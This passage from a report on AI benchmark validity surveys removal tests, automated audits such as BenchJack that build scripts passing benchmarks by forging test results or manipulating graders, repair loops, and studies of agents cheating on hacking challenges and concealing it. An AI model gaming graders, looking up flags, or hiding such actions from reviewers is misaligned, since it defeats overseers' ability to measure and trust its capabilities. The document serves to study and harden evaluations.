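The filtered models might have done badly because the filter had also removed examples of multiple-choice questions. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues trained one filtered and one unfiltered model on nearly 99,000 documents of multiple-choice questions from another benchmark. Both gained about two points on the robust set, and the gap between them stayed at about ten points, so unfamiliarity with the format does not explain the filtered model's lower score.

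Developers still use the original WMDP questions. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives scores between 78.1% and 86.4% for four models on all 1,273 biology questions. These scores are better compared with the 50% to 55% that models can get from the answer options alone than with the 25% expected from guessing. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives scores from 62.4% to 78.2% on the 408 chemistry questions, also with four options, and its only baseline is random guessing. The 50% to 55% range comes from biology and may not apply to chemistry, but running the chemistry test without the questions would take little compute.

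Newer biology tests give models tasks instead of multiple-choice questions, so a model can't pass by picking the longest answer. *ABC-Bench* (2026) recommends testing models as agents, on tasks that match the steps of a route to serious harm, and comparing them with clearly specified groups of people. A human baseline can't replace a removal test, though, because people may need expertise for a task that an agent can pass by finding a published protocol.

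### Hacking challenges that nobody has solved yet

Agents can neither remember nor look up solutions to fresh challenges, so *CTFusion* (2026) evaluates them in live hacking competitions. Its agents solved 14.4% of the reused challenges in NYU CTF Bench and 6.3% of the live ones, according to *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026). The live challenges may simply have been harder, a problem that a comparison on the same challenges would avoid. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) reports such a comparison from the same project, in which discarding 71 cases of memorisation lowered the average success rate by 29%.

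Adding web search raised one agent's score from 12.59% to 24.07%, and several of the flags it submitted came from published solutions. The rest of the gain may have come from reading about tools and techniques, which is legitimate if the claim about the agent's ability allows research.

*CTFusion* also describes telling agents to rely on their own reasoning and not on prior knowledge of the challenge. Results for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash fell by about a third. But the instruction may also keep a model from using general hacking knowledge, which was allowed. Giving the same instruction on live challenges would be a useful control, because there is no solution to remember and any fall would come from the instruction itself.

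Agents probably don't recite memorised flags very often. *CyberEvolver* (2026) searched successful runs for flags that agents had submitted before doing any real work, or that had not appeared in anything they had seen, and generally did not find either. CAISI found in its own records that agents often tried to guess Cybench flags from the challenge description but never succeeded. Agents could still remember a walkthrough, follow its steps and find the flag in the normal way.

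### When remembering counts as the capability

It can seem unfair to penalize a model for using its memory, since people rely on theirs too. A programmer who knows where Django keeps its code is better at repairing Django. For some claims, memory is what the evaluator wants to measure. If the claim is that a model knows hazardous biology, recalling a fact is the capability, and only the clues in the answer options are a shortcut.

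If a test is meant to show that an agent can repair new bugs, remembering the official repair is a shortcut, because a new bug has no official repair yet. CAISI applies a similar standard to answers that agents find during a test, objecting to information that goes beyond what the evaluator intended and what would be available in the real setting. By that standard, remembering a published exploit, like looking one up, is legitimate in a test of attacks on known vulnerabilities but a shortcut in a test of finding unknown ones.

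The term "software engineering ability" is too vague to settle whether a model's memory of a project should count. A reasonable test is whether the memory would help with the next problem. Knowing how Django works would help, but remembering one old repair usually would not. Chen and colleagues' disguise hides both, so some of the 11 points that GPT-5.4-mini lost may reflect useful knowledge of the projects. New bugs in old, well-known projects would separate the two, because the model could still use its knowledge of the project but would have no repair to remember.

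The wording of a claim matters just as much when a model fails. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models knew little hazardous biology, but they answered well when the researchers included a scientific abstract containing the answer. Their low scores support the claim that they lack the knowledge, but not that they would be useless to someone who could supply the right paper.

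## Building agents that score without doing the task

A removal test takes something away from an agent that is trying to do the task, whereas an adversarial audit leaves the test unchanged and runs an agent built to pass without doing the task. The auditor reads the benchmark, looks for a flaw that gives unearned credit, and writes a program that exploits it. If a script without the capability passes 90% of the tasks, the test doesn't require that capability at any threshold ε below 90%.

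A script that scores without doing the task proves that the evaluation can be passed without the capability only if the script has the same resources as an agent in a real run. A program that edits the grader before the test begins doesn't prove this, because no agent under test can do that. Running the script takes no ability, even though writing it may take a good programmer. In a test of hacking, an agent that invents an attack on its grader during the run has shown that it can exploit a software flaw, though not in the program it was meant to attack. An agent that copies a published attack hasn't shown that it can find and exploit a flaw itself.

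### How BenchJack audits a benchmark

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) automated this kind of audit in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*. Their system, BenchJack, gives a coding agent the benchmark's source code and leads it through three stages. They used Anthropic's Claude Code as the agent in their experiments.

BenchJack starts by mapping the evaluation. It lists the tasks, finds the code that scores them, and marks every point where something the tested agent produced enters the grader. It then scans for eight classes of flaw, which Wang and colleagues drew from reported incidents:

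| Class of flaw | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation failure | Agent and grader share files, a machine or a running program | The agent can alter tools that the grader uses later |
| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the reference answers | NetArena's public repository holds 5,000 questions with their answers |
| Code execution in the grader | The grader runs the agent's text as program code | An answer can change how the grader compares answers |
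| Judge manipulation | The agent's answer goes straight into the instructions of a model that grades it | An answer can tell the judge to pass it |
| Weak text matching | The grader only looks for the right word somewhere in the answer | A long list of possible values passes |
| Gaps in the logic | Some path through the grader skips the check | MLE-bench does not treat an error during grading as a failure |
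| Trust in untrusted output | The grader reads a result that the agent could have written | FrontierSWE takes the score from a file open to the agent |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has rights that the task doesn't need | Administrator rights or open internet access |

In the third stage, BenchJack writes an attack and runs it through the benchmark's official starting command. A script usually sends prepared replies in place of the language model. The attack may use only the information and actions available to a model in a normal run, and it may not change the benchmark beforehand. BenchJack looks at the tasks where the attack failed, revises it and tries again. A pass from the official grader confirms that a suspected flaw is real and not a misreading of the code.

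Wang and colleagues also turned the eight classes into the Agent-Eval Checklist, 30 yes-or-no questions for benchmark designers. It is narrower than the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and mostly concerns security. Under the checklist, designers should run the grader outside the agent's environment, try a do-nothing agent on every task, and consider what would happen if the agent controlled each input that the grader reads.

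### Forged test results in SWE-bench

On SWE-bench Verified, an agent submits a patch, a set of changes to a project's code. The benchmark applies the patch inside a container, a closed-off environment with its own files, and runs the project's tests there. The grader reads the printed results to determine which tests passed.

The benchmark restores the official test files before the tests run, so an agent can't simply rewrite them. But it keeps any other new files the patch adds, including settings files that the testing program loads automatically and that can change the results it reports. Wang and colleagues wrote a nine-line patch that caused every test to be reported as passed, whatever the state of the code, and it passed all 500 tasks.

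The weakness is that the agent's code runs in the same place as the tests and can change the results before the grader reads them. Better tests would not have prevented this, because the forged report would have covered them too.

### Near-perfect scores on nine benchmarks

BenchJack reported 219 flaws across ten benchmarks and built a working attack on each benchmark. The attacks passed about 90% or more of the tasks on nine of them. The exception was AgentBench, which mixes different kinds of task. The attack there passed 300 of 903 tasks, all of them database tasks. The number of flaws is a poor guide to how much they can inflate a score, because most flaws affected either a single task or the whole benchmark, and one that affects the whole benchmark can be enough for a perfect score.

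Some of the passes behind the near-perfect scores relied on a shortcut that a model under test could not normally use. On WebArena, the scripted stand-in also replied in place of the model that judges some of the answers.

Other scores may have been too low, since a better attack might have scored higher. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) describes an earlier audit by the same team, in which the attack scored 73% on OSWorld. BenchJack's attack later passed all of OSWorld's 369 tasks.

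### Repairs that failed and repairs that held

Wang and colleagues then gave a second coding agent each attack, along with the list of flaws, and had it repair the benchmark. Almost all the original attacks stopped working. BenchJack then audited the repaired versions and looked for new attacks. These percentages are calculated from the task counts in the paper:

| Benchmark | Tasks passed by the original attack (%) | Tasks passed by a new attack after repair (%) |
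|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 100 | 6 |
| OSWorld | 100 | 8 |
| AgentBench | 33 | 15 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 100 | 23 |
| NetArena | 99 | 69 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 100 | 80 |
| SkillsBench | 90 | 90 |
| Terminal-Bench | 100 | 95 |
| MLE-bench | 99 | 99 |
| FrontierSWE | 100 | 100 |

Replaying only the old attacks would have made nearly all ten benchmarks look fixed. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, where one of their own repairs blocked a recorded attack but left the protected information reachable by another route. They now also rerun repaired tasks with fresh agents.

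Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, shows why a shared environment is hard to repair. The agent has administrator rights in the container where the tests later run. The repair surrounded the test output with secret random markers so the grader could ignore anything printed elsewhere. But the agent could replace the program that runs the tests, and its forged results then appeared between the markers. New attacks also got around the repairs to SkillsBench, which deleted suspicious files only below a certain size, and to SWE-bench Verified, which banned only a fixed list of file names.

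Any check that shares an environment with the agent depends on files and programs the agent may have already changed. Wang and colleagues found that the best predictor of a lasting repair was whether the data the grader reads come from a different user account, process or container than the agent's. If they don't, the designer has to rebuild the evaluation.

MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, failed for a different reason. Its hidden test answers come from data anyone can download. The repair separated the agent from the grader by moving the answers out of the agent's container, but the agent still had internet access and could match the test questions to the public data.

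The result for FrontierSWE, a set of 17 long programming tasks, is less reliable. The auditors could not obtain the proper containers and used minimal substitutes that lacked most of the task files. As a result, several test scripts stopped early and left a forged score in place. Wang and colleagues say the attack also works where the scripts run properly. This is plausible because the agent and grader share a container there too.

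SWE-bench Pro did better because its repair moved the code that interprets the test results out of the container and cut off the network. The 23% average comes entirely from projects written in Python, where the new attack passed 171 of 266 tasks, or 64%.

Wang and colleagues continued with the four benchmarks at the top of the table. After three rounds of attack and repair, BenchJack could pass fewer than 10% of the tasks on each of them, and none on WebArena or OSWorld. They describe this as a fall from near 100%, although AgentBench had started at 33%. They picked these four because the first repair had worked on them, so three rounds may not be enough for a typical benchmark.

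A low figure can also mean that a repair has shut out honest agents. The procedure has an attacker and a defender, but nobody who tries to solve the repaired tasks. One repair to OSWorld gives zero on every task where the grader reads the expected answer from the machine the agent controls. This stops forgery, but an honest agent can't pass those tasks either.

### Moving the grader out of the agent's reach

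The ten benchmarks differ in many ways besides isolation. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner comparison by separating the agent from the grader on the same 102 Terminal-Bench tasks. After the agent finishes, the system copies its expected output files into a fresh sandbox that contains the grader and that the agent can never access.

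Copies of a fairly weak model, GPT-5.6-Luna, then attacked and repaired each task for up to 15 rounds. The attacking copy could read the grader's code. The system accepted a repair only if a reviewing model approved it, the stored honest solutions still passed, and a new agent could solve the task from the description alone.

Stronger models then attacked the results. The table shows the share of tasks on which Claude Opus 5 succeeded at least once in three attempts (%):

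| Version of the tasks | Honest solving | Attack without hints | Attack using published methods | Attack with the grader's code visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.1 | 87.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Repaired only | 96.1 | 53.9 | 94.1 | 97.1 |
| Separated only | 99.0 | 47.1 | 27.5 | 99.0 |
| Separated and repaired | 98.0 | 17.6 | 6.9 | 71.6 |

Fifteen rounds of repair without separation hardly affected the published attacks, most of which replace the programs that run the tests. Separation alone cut their success rate from 100% to 27.5%. This comparison is stronger evidence than the one across benchmarks, because the tasks and the attacker stayed the same.

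Separating the grader from the agent did almost nothing to stop an attacker who could read the grader's code, because the grader still has to examine something the agent made. In one task, the agent had to fix a bug in Astropy, an astronomy library. The system initially copied the agent's whole project folder to the grader, including any tests the agent had altered. Later repairs limited the copy to the file with the fix and added tests the agent couldn't change. After all the repairs, Opus 5 could still cheat on most of the 102 tasks if it saw the grader's code.

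The same happened on KernelBench, where agents write fast programs for graphics chips. Opus 5 could not cheat on any of the 53 repaired tasks without the grader's code, but it cheated on 88.7% of them when it had the code. An audit that finds no successful cheats, like BenchJack's on WebArena and OSWorld, therefore applies only to the attacker it tested and the information that attacker had.

When Zeng and colleagues left out the three checks that honest solutions still work after a repair, Opus 5's honest success rate on the Terminal-Bench tasks fell to 73.5%. Testing repairs only against stored solutions can miss problems. One repair passed all 11 stored solutions, but a new agent failed because its program needed a file that the repair had stopped copying. The full procedure cost about $1.45 per task in recorded model fees, so money is not much of an obstacle.

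### Attackers who could not see the grader

Zeng and colleagues also report a separate audit of 1,860 terminal tasks from five collections, in which the agents couldn't read the grader's code, as is usual in an ordinary run. Three models received each task's description and an instruction to pass without doing the intended work. At least one succeeded on 409 tasks, or 22%. A model labelled each pass as a cheat or an honest solution. The researchers checked the labels on the first 49 of these tasks and found no honest solution labelled as a cheat.

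Much of the difference from BenchJack's near-perfect scores comes from how much information the attackers had. Gemini 3.1 Pro cheated successfully on 37.3% of the original versions of the 102 tasks without hints, and on 95.1% with the grader's code. Comparing the two percentages isolates the effect of seeing the code, but neither shows how common flaws are, because these tasks were already known to be vulnerable.

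*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from KernelBench. The score on one task was a reference program's running time divided by that of the agent's program, so an agent could raise it by slowing down the reference. None of 49 attempts without access to the code found this method, but attackers who could read the code used it twice.

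The two audits also differed in that BenchJack looked for one flaw that would pass every task, whereas each terminal attacker worked on a single task. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) reports that the attacks it recorded exploited individual tasks, not the system that runs them all. In 62% of them, the agent submitted a program that passed the tests but contained no real logic. Weak tests in one task don't help an agent cheat on the next, but it can exploit a flaw in the shared system on all of them. Once Opus 5 had the published methods, it could cheat on all 102 tasks without seeing the grader.

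Too few attempts are a less likely explanation. Bercovich and colleagues ran over 40,000, or more than 20 per task.

The lower figure is a reasonable guide for an agent facing an unfamiliar test. But many graders' code is public, as are several of the attacks. A model trained on either may have much of the information that BenchJack had.

The 22% is also uncertain, because three papers from 2026 report the same 3,632 recorded attacks but count the vulnerable tasks differently. Bercovich and colleagues counted 331 in April, Zhong and colleagues 323 in June, and Zeng and colleagues 409 in October. The June paper gave the share as 16%, partly because it counted tasks twice if they appeared in two collections. The count for Terminal-Bench 2.0 rose from 13 of its 89 tasks in June to 47 in October, without an explanation. Maintainers have since revised 28 of the 89 tasks after community review,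 according to *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026), so both counts may be out of date.

A capable model used as the attacker may also simply do the task. In the terminal audit, Bercovich and colleagues counted 1,119 cheats and 1,027 honest solutions among Claude Opus 4.6's passing runs, and 1,495 cheats and 38 honest solutions among Gemini 3.1 Pro's. The auditor can't tell from an honest pass whether the task also has a shortcut. BenchJack's scripts avoid this problem because they can't solve the tasks.

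### What an attack can miss

An attack proves that a route to a passing score exists, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not show models taking these routes in normal evaluations. Some of the attacks may also be hard for a model to invent during a run. Agents may therefore have earned their published scores honestly even on a benchmark that a script can pass completely. Luo and colleagues also distinguish between the exploits a benchmark permits, which a scan can list, and those agents used, which appear in the records of real runs. BenchJack's 100% on SWE-bench Verified does not measure how inflated the published scores are, but it is a good reason to repair the benchmark and inspect the runs behind those scores.

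Attackers also tend to overlook tasks that can be solved honestly with less skill than the benchmark claims to test. They are looking for a way to avoid the work, so they have little reason to ask how much skill it takes. For example, an agent that types the right command in one of OSWorld's terminal-only tasks has done the task, so an auditor looking for cheats would have nothing to report. None of the 30 questions in the Agent-Eval Checklist covers whether the honest solution requires the claimed capability.

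An auditor who starts from the capability claim can find tasks that an agent can pass without that capability. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), which tests long sequences of requests to online services, had its finished grader independently audited before reporting any scores. One task was supposed to make the agent go through many pages of results, but a summary page also gave the total. The designers removed that total and put a marker on the last page. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes a task that seemed to test whether an agent could solve partial differential equations. After a minimal program passed without solving them, the researchers concluded that it tested whether an agent could deliver a program that worked with a specified interface.

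An ordinary attack won't reveal that a grader is too strict, because strictness doesn't help an attacker. In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, 24 of the 28 grading defects rejected correct work and only two accepted wrong work. An evaluator can look for both kinds of defect by giving the grader solutions of known quality. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) did this for SWE-bench Verified with the official repair, an empty repair, and the official repair with one of its added lines removed. The incomplete repair is useful because it resembles an honest mistake, unlike a do-nothing agent or a forged test result.

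Some agents also pass while causing damage that the grader never checks for. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) points out that earlier audits, including BenchJack, did not test whether a successful agent had also changed data outside its task. A reader of the source code for WorkArena, a set of office tasks, reported that the grader for deleting a record would also accept a run that deleted unrelated records.

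## Reading the records of real runs

Finding out whether models take shortcuts like BenchJack's in ordinary runs requires reading the traces. A suspicious action in a trace doesn't prove that an agent passed by taking a shortcut, because agents open files they never use and try tricks that earn them nothing.

Shao and colleagues ask for proof that the agent could reach a shortcut, that it used the shortcut, and that the grader gave credit for the result. One run on AutoLab, a set of research and engineering tasks, meets all three conditions. The agent had to design a sorting network, a fixed list of comparisons that puts 16 numbers in order, with as few comparisons as possible. The task's metadata pointed to a known network with 60 comparisons. The agent submitted that published network, with no sign that it had searched for one itself, and the grader gave it full marks.

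In another AutoLab task, the agent could have read the expected results of a database operation from a folder in its sandbox. It wrote a working program without using those results, so its score is valid. A score can also be meaningless when the agent has not used a shortcut. In WildClawBench, an agent read a book chapter that it was supposed to summarise and then stopped. The grader gave full marks to the empty submission, even though its own check had marked the submission invalid.

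### Auditing 2,385 runs with HackDetect

HackDetect, the audit method that Shao and colleagues built around this chain, uses four saved records: the task's rules, the trace, the submitted work and the grader's output. It first searches the trace for events that might matter, such as a read from a private folder. A model, normally GPT-5.5, then examines each event and decides whether the three links hold. The model can open more of the saved files but cannot run code or redo the task. It must cite the exact lines it relied on, and a program rejects any citation that doesn't exist, but the model can still misread the lines it cites.

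Shao and colleagues sort shortcuts by where they enter the test:

| Source of exposure | What the agent can reach | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Answer source | A published solution | The agent finds the paper behind a science question and copies its result |
| Hidden state | Files that the designers meant to withhold | The agent reads the official repair and the hidden tests in its own container |
| Generation mechanism | Regularities in how a program made the task | The agent tries about 200,000 random seeds until it can predict a simulation |
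| Interaction feedback | The grader's replies to earlier attempts | Error reports from over 400 submissions reveal the hidden targets |
| Evaluation pipeline | Flaws in the scoring | A speed test reuses its warm-up inputs, so the agent returns stored answers |

The audit covered 2,385 traces from 15 benchmarks. The share with a supported finding ranged from 0%, in five groups of traces, to 67.0% on Frontier Science, a set of scientific research questions. The percentages measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the benchmarks. The Frontier Science figure is 331 of 494 passing runs, but GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 made 960 attempts in all, so just over a third of all attempts were affected. The AutoLab figure of 66.7% is the share of tasks that had a shortcut available (24 of 36), and several of the agents did the work without using one.

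For five other benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified (21.7%) and Terminal-Bench (7.7%), the auditors had picked out suspicious traces beforehand. Shao and colleagues warn that these rates do not measure how common the problem is across each full benchmark.

To check HackDetect's accuracy, people labelled 53 Frontier Science traces by hand. They found 38 in which the agent had copied from the source paper, and HackDetect flagged 29 of those, a recall of 0.76. It flagged 31 traces in total, so its precision, the share of flags that were right, was 0.94. Precision was this high partly because the sample held only 12 honest derivations, of which HackDetect flagged two. If its error rates were the same on a benchmark where only 5% of runs used a shortcut, about four in five of its flags would be wrong.

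Twelve runs are too few for a firm estimate, and HackDetect did better on a sample from MLS-Bench, a test of machine-learning research. It agreed with all 21 human labels there, including those for runs in which the agent read a hidden file but didn't use it. Still, precision measured on a benchmark where most passes are bad doesn't carry over to one where most are good.

### How much a shortcut adds to a score

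Shao and colleagues could calculate score inflation in the five cases where they had a comparable score without the shortcut. It ranged from 0.45 to 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. The empty book summary had the highest inflation because its score fell from full marks to zero once the grader checked that submissions were valid. Two cases, at 0.84 and 0.86, came from another benchmark, EdgeBench, whose developers had reported them independently. The five cases were not randomly drawn from ordinary runs, so the range shows how much a flaw can inflate a score but doesn't estimate typical inflation.

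The lowest figure comes from Frontier Science, where runs that closely matched the source paper averaged 0.850 and the remaining runs averaged 0.403. Nobody removed the papers, so the difference of 0.447 is between agents that found the paper and agents that didn't, and those may also have differed in persistence or skill. The difference is therefore weaker evidence than a removal test would give.

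A clearer case comes from causal discovery, where a program has to work out from data which variables influence which others. Detecting that two variables are related is fairly easy, but telling which is the cause is much harder. The program that generated the data for one MLS-Bench task listed every cause before its effects. An agent's code considered only earlier variables as possible causes of later ones, and its score rose from 0.018 to 0.639.

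The agent broke no rule, and restricting the possible causes is a normal technique in the field. A reviewer who read the code without knowing how the generator ordered its variables would see a sensible modelling choice. Shuffling the variables before the agent receives them removes the clue without changing the statistical problem. Shao and colleagues constructed this case as a probe, and HackDetect found nothing in 139 ordinary traces from the same benchmark. The gain of 0.621 therefore measures how much an agent benefits when it exploits the flaw, but agents may rarely do so.

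### Three estimates of cheating on Cybench

Published estimates of cheating on the hacking benchmark Cybench vary widely. Hamin and Edelman report that agents cheated successfully in at least 0.3% of the Cybench logs at CAISI, part of the standards institute NIST. *Every Model Cheats*, by Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues at the security company Dreadnode (2026), reports cheating in 37.1% of passes. It also cites an audit called Meerkat, which found cheating in 16 of 464 successful traces, or 3.4%.

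| Audit | Rate | Share of what | What counted | Models implicated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government logs | 0.3% | All runs | A pass obtained from an online flag or walkthrough | 2 of 11 |
| Meerkat | 3.4% | Successful runs | A pass obtained from a published solution or by overwriting tests | 4 |
| Dreadnode | 37.1% | Successful runs | A pass in a run that included any attempt to cheat | 21 of 22 |

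The different denominators explain only a little of the gap between these rates. Dreadnode's 37.1% is 78 of 210 successful runs. Those 78 are 15.4% of all 506 runs made under the same conditions, which is still about 50 times the government's rate, also calculated over all runs. Meerkat and Dreadnode both divided by successful runs, and their rates differ by a factor of eleven.

The difference in how CAISI and Dreadnode defined cheating matters more. CAISI counted a run only if the agent had found the answer online and a person had confirmed it. Dreadnode's reviewers counted any search that named the challenge or the competition, even if it found no solution. Under that definition, a run in which the agent searched for a walkthrough, found nothing useful and then broke the cipher itself counts as a cheated pass. In terms of Shao and colleagues' chain, Dreadnode established that the agent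 looked for a shortcut, but not always that the shortcut produced the flag. CAISI also saw far more attempts than successes in its logs, but it did not calculate a comparable rate for attempts.

The agents also had different access to the internet. CAISI's agents had a command line and Python, which let them download a page if they could find it. Dreadnode's agents also had tools for searching the web and extracting text from pages, so they could get a walkthrough with one tool call. Of the 167 runs with a cheating attempt in Dreadnode's main condition, 161 involved web search.

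Most of CAISI's models date from 2025 or earlier, and most of Dreadnode's date from 2026. DeepSeek-R1-0528 was the only model in both audits, and neither group caught it cheating, although it also passed none of Dreadnode's tasks in that condition. CAISI used all 40 challenges, while Dreadnode used only the 23 of medium difficulty. Agents may be more likely to search when a challenge is neither quick to solve nor hopeless, but neither group tested that.

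Kouremetis and colleagues suggest that other evaluators' instructions may already have suppressed some cheating. This can't explain the low rate at CAISI, because its earlier instructions for Cybench did not forbid looking up flags or walkthroughs, according to its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*.

No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, so nobody can say how much of the gap each accounts for. The 0.3% is a minimum for older agents without a search tool, while the 37.1% is a rate for newer agents with one, under a definition that includes failed searches. The two figures are therefore compatible, and neither is a general rate of cheating on Cybench.

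### Pass rate and solve rate

Kouremetis and colleagues ran each of their 22 models once on each of the 23 challenges under three sets of instructions, which gave 1,518 traces. The main set did not mention cheating. The standard set told the model to solve the challenge legitimately and not to search for the flag or solution. The severe set said that the evaluation was monitored, listed the forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure. The researchers dropped Grok 4.20's 23 runs under the standard set. In most of them, the model had stopped without doing anything.

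The pass rates for the two anti-cheating versions below are calculated from the counts in the paper:

| Instructions on cheating | Runs with an attempt (%) | Pass rate (%) | Solve rate (%) | Cheated passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.0 | 41.5 | 26.1 | 78 |
| Standard | 18.6 | 42.2 | 36.0 | 30 |
| Severe | 8.5 | 36.6 | 34.4 | 11 |

Without instructions, the pass rate was 41.5% and the solve rate was 26.1%. Kouremetis and colleagues attribute the whole gap to cheating and say some models' scores were inflated up to five times. But a model that cheated on a challenge may still have been able to solve it. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 challenges without instructions, only 8 of them cleanly. When told not to cheat, it passed 20, all cleanly.

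The same thing happened across the group. Excluding Grok 4.20, the other models passed 205 challenges without instructions and 204 with the standard instructions, but their clean passes rose from 130 to 174. Apparently the models could solve many of the challenges they had been looking up.

Score inflation is therefore probably closer to 7 points than to 15. The 7 points are the difference between the original pass rate and the solve rate under the severe instructions. This estimate is rough. It is too low if some cheating went undetected, since the internet was still available, and too high if the warning discouraged some legitimate research.

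In a dangerous-capability test, the original solve rate could understate what the model can do, which is the worse error. An evaluator who discarded every cheated pass would have concluded that Opus 4.8 could solve 8 challenges, when it could solve at least 20. To learn how many challenges a model can solve, the evaluator has to rerun the discarded ones with the shortcut blocked.

Telling models not to cheat takes almost no effort and removed most of the cheated passes, but eight models still had at least one cheated pass under the severe version of the instructions. The number of runs with web searches fell from 161 to 25 under the severe version, while the number with attempts to find the flag in the sandbox rose from 15 to 20. Seven models made such attempts only when given instructions not to cheat.

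Results for individual models are less certain, because each model attempted each challenge only once and chance alone can move a model's total by about four. In a shorter account of *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) writes that the prompt backfired on four models, but *Every Model Cheats* itself treats the increases as indistinguishable from noise.

AISI's tests also set rules, and their results fit the view that instructions affect how often models try to cheat. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, GPT-5.4 tried in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%). In Dreadnode's study, the same model did so on 56.5% of challenges without instructions, 30.4% with standard instructions and 8.7% with severe ones. AISI's rates for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 also fall between Dreadnode's highest and lowest, although the two groups used different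 tasks.

### Runs that graders wrongly failed

Reviewers looking for cheats mostly read passing runs. Some failing runs are also scored wrongly, which makes agents look weaker than they are. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. Two models reviewed every run, including the screenshots. Two groups of people then independently reviewed 104 of the runs, including every run the models disagreed on.

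They judged 15.3% of the recorded failures to be wrong, with a 95% interval from 10.4% to 22.0%. In 16 runs (10.7%), the agent had done the task but the grader rejected the result. In another 7 (4.7%), the task was impossible. For example, one OSWorld task required reporting the battery level on a virtual machine that had no battery information.

The rate of wrong failures varied by benchmark. On WebArena, graders rejected correct work in 5 of 23 runs, mostly because they compared the answer with a fixed text. On AssistantBench, which uses the live web, 5 of 23 tasks were impossible because of obstacles such as dead search engines and tests meant to block bots. Dong and colleagues found no wrong verdicts among WorkArena's 24 runs. With so few runs from each benchmark, these differences are rough, and the overall rate of 15.3% depends on how many runs came from each.

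If an agent passes 40% of a benchmark's tasks and the grader has wrongly rejected 10.7% of the rest, correcting those errors would add about 6 points to the agent's score. The impossible tasks would add no passes, but the evaluator should leave them out of the task total. Dong and colleagues sampled only failures, so their audit can't show whether wrongly accepted runs would cancel the gain.

When Kirgis and colleagues corrected tau-bench's airline scores, they dropped 25 of the 50 tasks, and the average share of tasks that agents passed in all five trials rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. They had started their search from tasks that almost no agent passed, and dropping such tasks raises the average whether or not they are flawed. They checked each one by hand, so the direction of the correction is sound, but some of the increase may come from examining the hard tasks most closely.

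An evaluation can also record a failure when the grader never ran. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) found this on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a public comparison of agents, again for tau-bench's airline tasks. Tau-bench computes a score only when a conversation formally ends. HAL's general-purpose scaffold often sent the customer a closing message and exited, which did not count as an ending. The grader ran on 51% of that scaffold's conversations, and HAL stored the others as failures. A scaffold written for the benchmark had 98% of its conversations graded and appeared 13 points better.

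Liu graded the missing conversations from the saved records, without rerunning any agent. The general scaffold's success rate rose from 0.30 to 0.43 and the gap closed. Most of the gain came from tasks that the benchmark passes whenever the database is unchanged, a rule that also lets a do-nothing agent pass. The rule helps both scaffolds, so the comparison between them is still fair, but 0.43 is a generous estimate of what the general scaffold can do. The result is firmer for tasks that require a change to the database, where the rate rose from 0.28 to 0.33. In all 23 newly credited runs on those tasks, the agent had made the required change itself.

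HAL's maintainers confirmed the error within five weeks and added a warning to the leaderboard. As of early November 2026, they had not changed the archived scores.

### What a reviewer can miss

Trace review depends on the trace recording only what the agent did. Liu found that in 68% of HAL's 2,334 airline records, the list of the agent's actions included actions by the grader. To check a result, the grader carried out the correct steps in the same environment, and the software logged them in the same list. In 58 records, the agent had used no tools but the list showed the complete correct solution, so a reviewer with only that list would credit the agent with the grader's work.

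Logs can also contain too little information. A reviewer needs the agent's instructions to tell whether a web search broke the rules, and the submitted work to tell whether a copied file mattered. Kirgis and colleagues therefore want evaluators to confirm that the logs contain every part of the run needed to answer their question before they ask a model to judge anything.

There are too many traces for people to read, so models have to do most of the reading, and these models make characteristic mistakes. Dreadnode's judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, tended to overlook cheating in traces of more than 100 messages, and the average trace had about 111. Dreadnode added a search for telltale text, such as competition names in web queries, and had a person settle the remaining disagreements.

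CAISI's reviewing models had trouble telling whether an agent had succeeded, and raised false alarms on hacking challenges until they received the intended solutions. In the final setup, described in CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), three models rate each trace separately, and CAISI reports a detection when their average confidence is at least 5 out of 10.

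Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) collect such lessons from AISI, CAISI and several other groups in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*. They advise having a person read some traces first, especially successes with suspiciously few steps and runs from agents that solved hard tasks but failed easy ones. They also warn that some models favour their own output when grading. This could affect HackDetect's Frontier Science results, since GPT-5.5 was both the usual judge and one of the two models evaluated. The rate was 65.0% for GPT-5.5's runs and 69.7% for Kimi K2.6's, a difference that could be due to chance.

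A common mistake is to check only the runs that a reviewing model has flagged. This measures false alarms but not missed cases. Dubois and colleagues recommend that people also read a sample of the unflagged runs. The sample has to be fairly large to be reassuring. If someone reads 60 unflagged runs and finds no shortcut, up to about 5% of all unflagged runs could still contain one, at 95% confidence.

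A reviewer has to examine the agent's commands and their results, because the agent may not disclose cheating. AISI found that models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked, and described it as wrong less than half the time. They also often took the forbidden action without mentioning it in their written reasoning.

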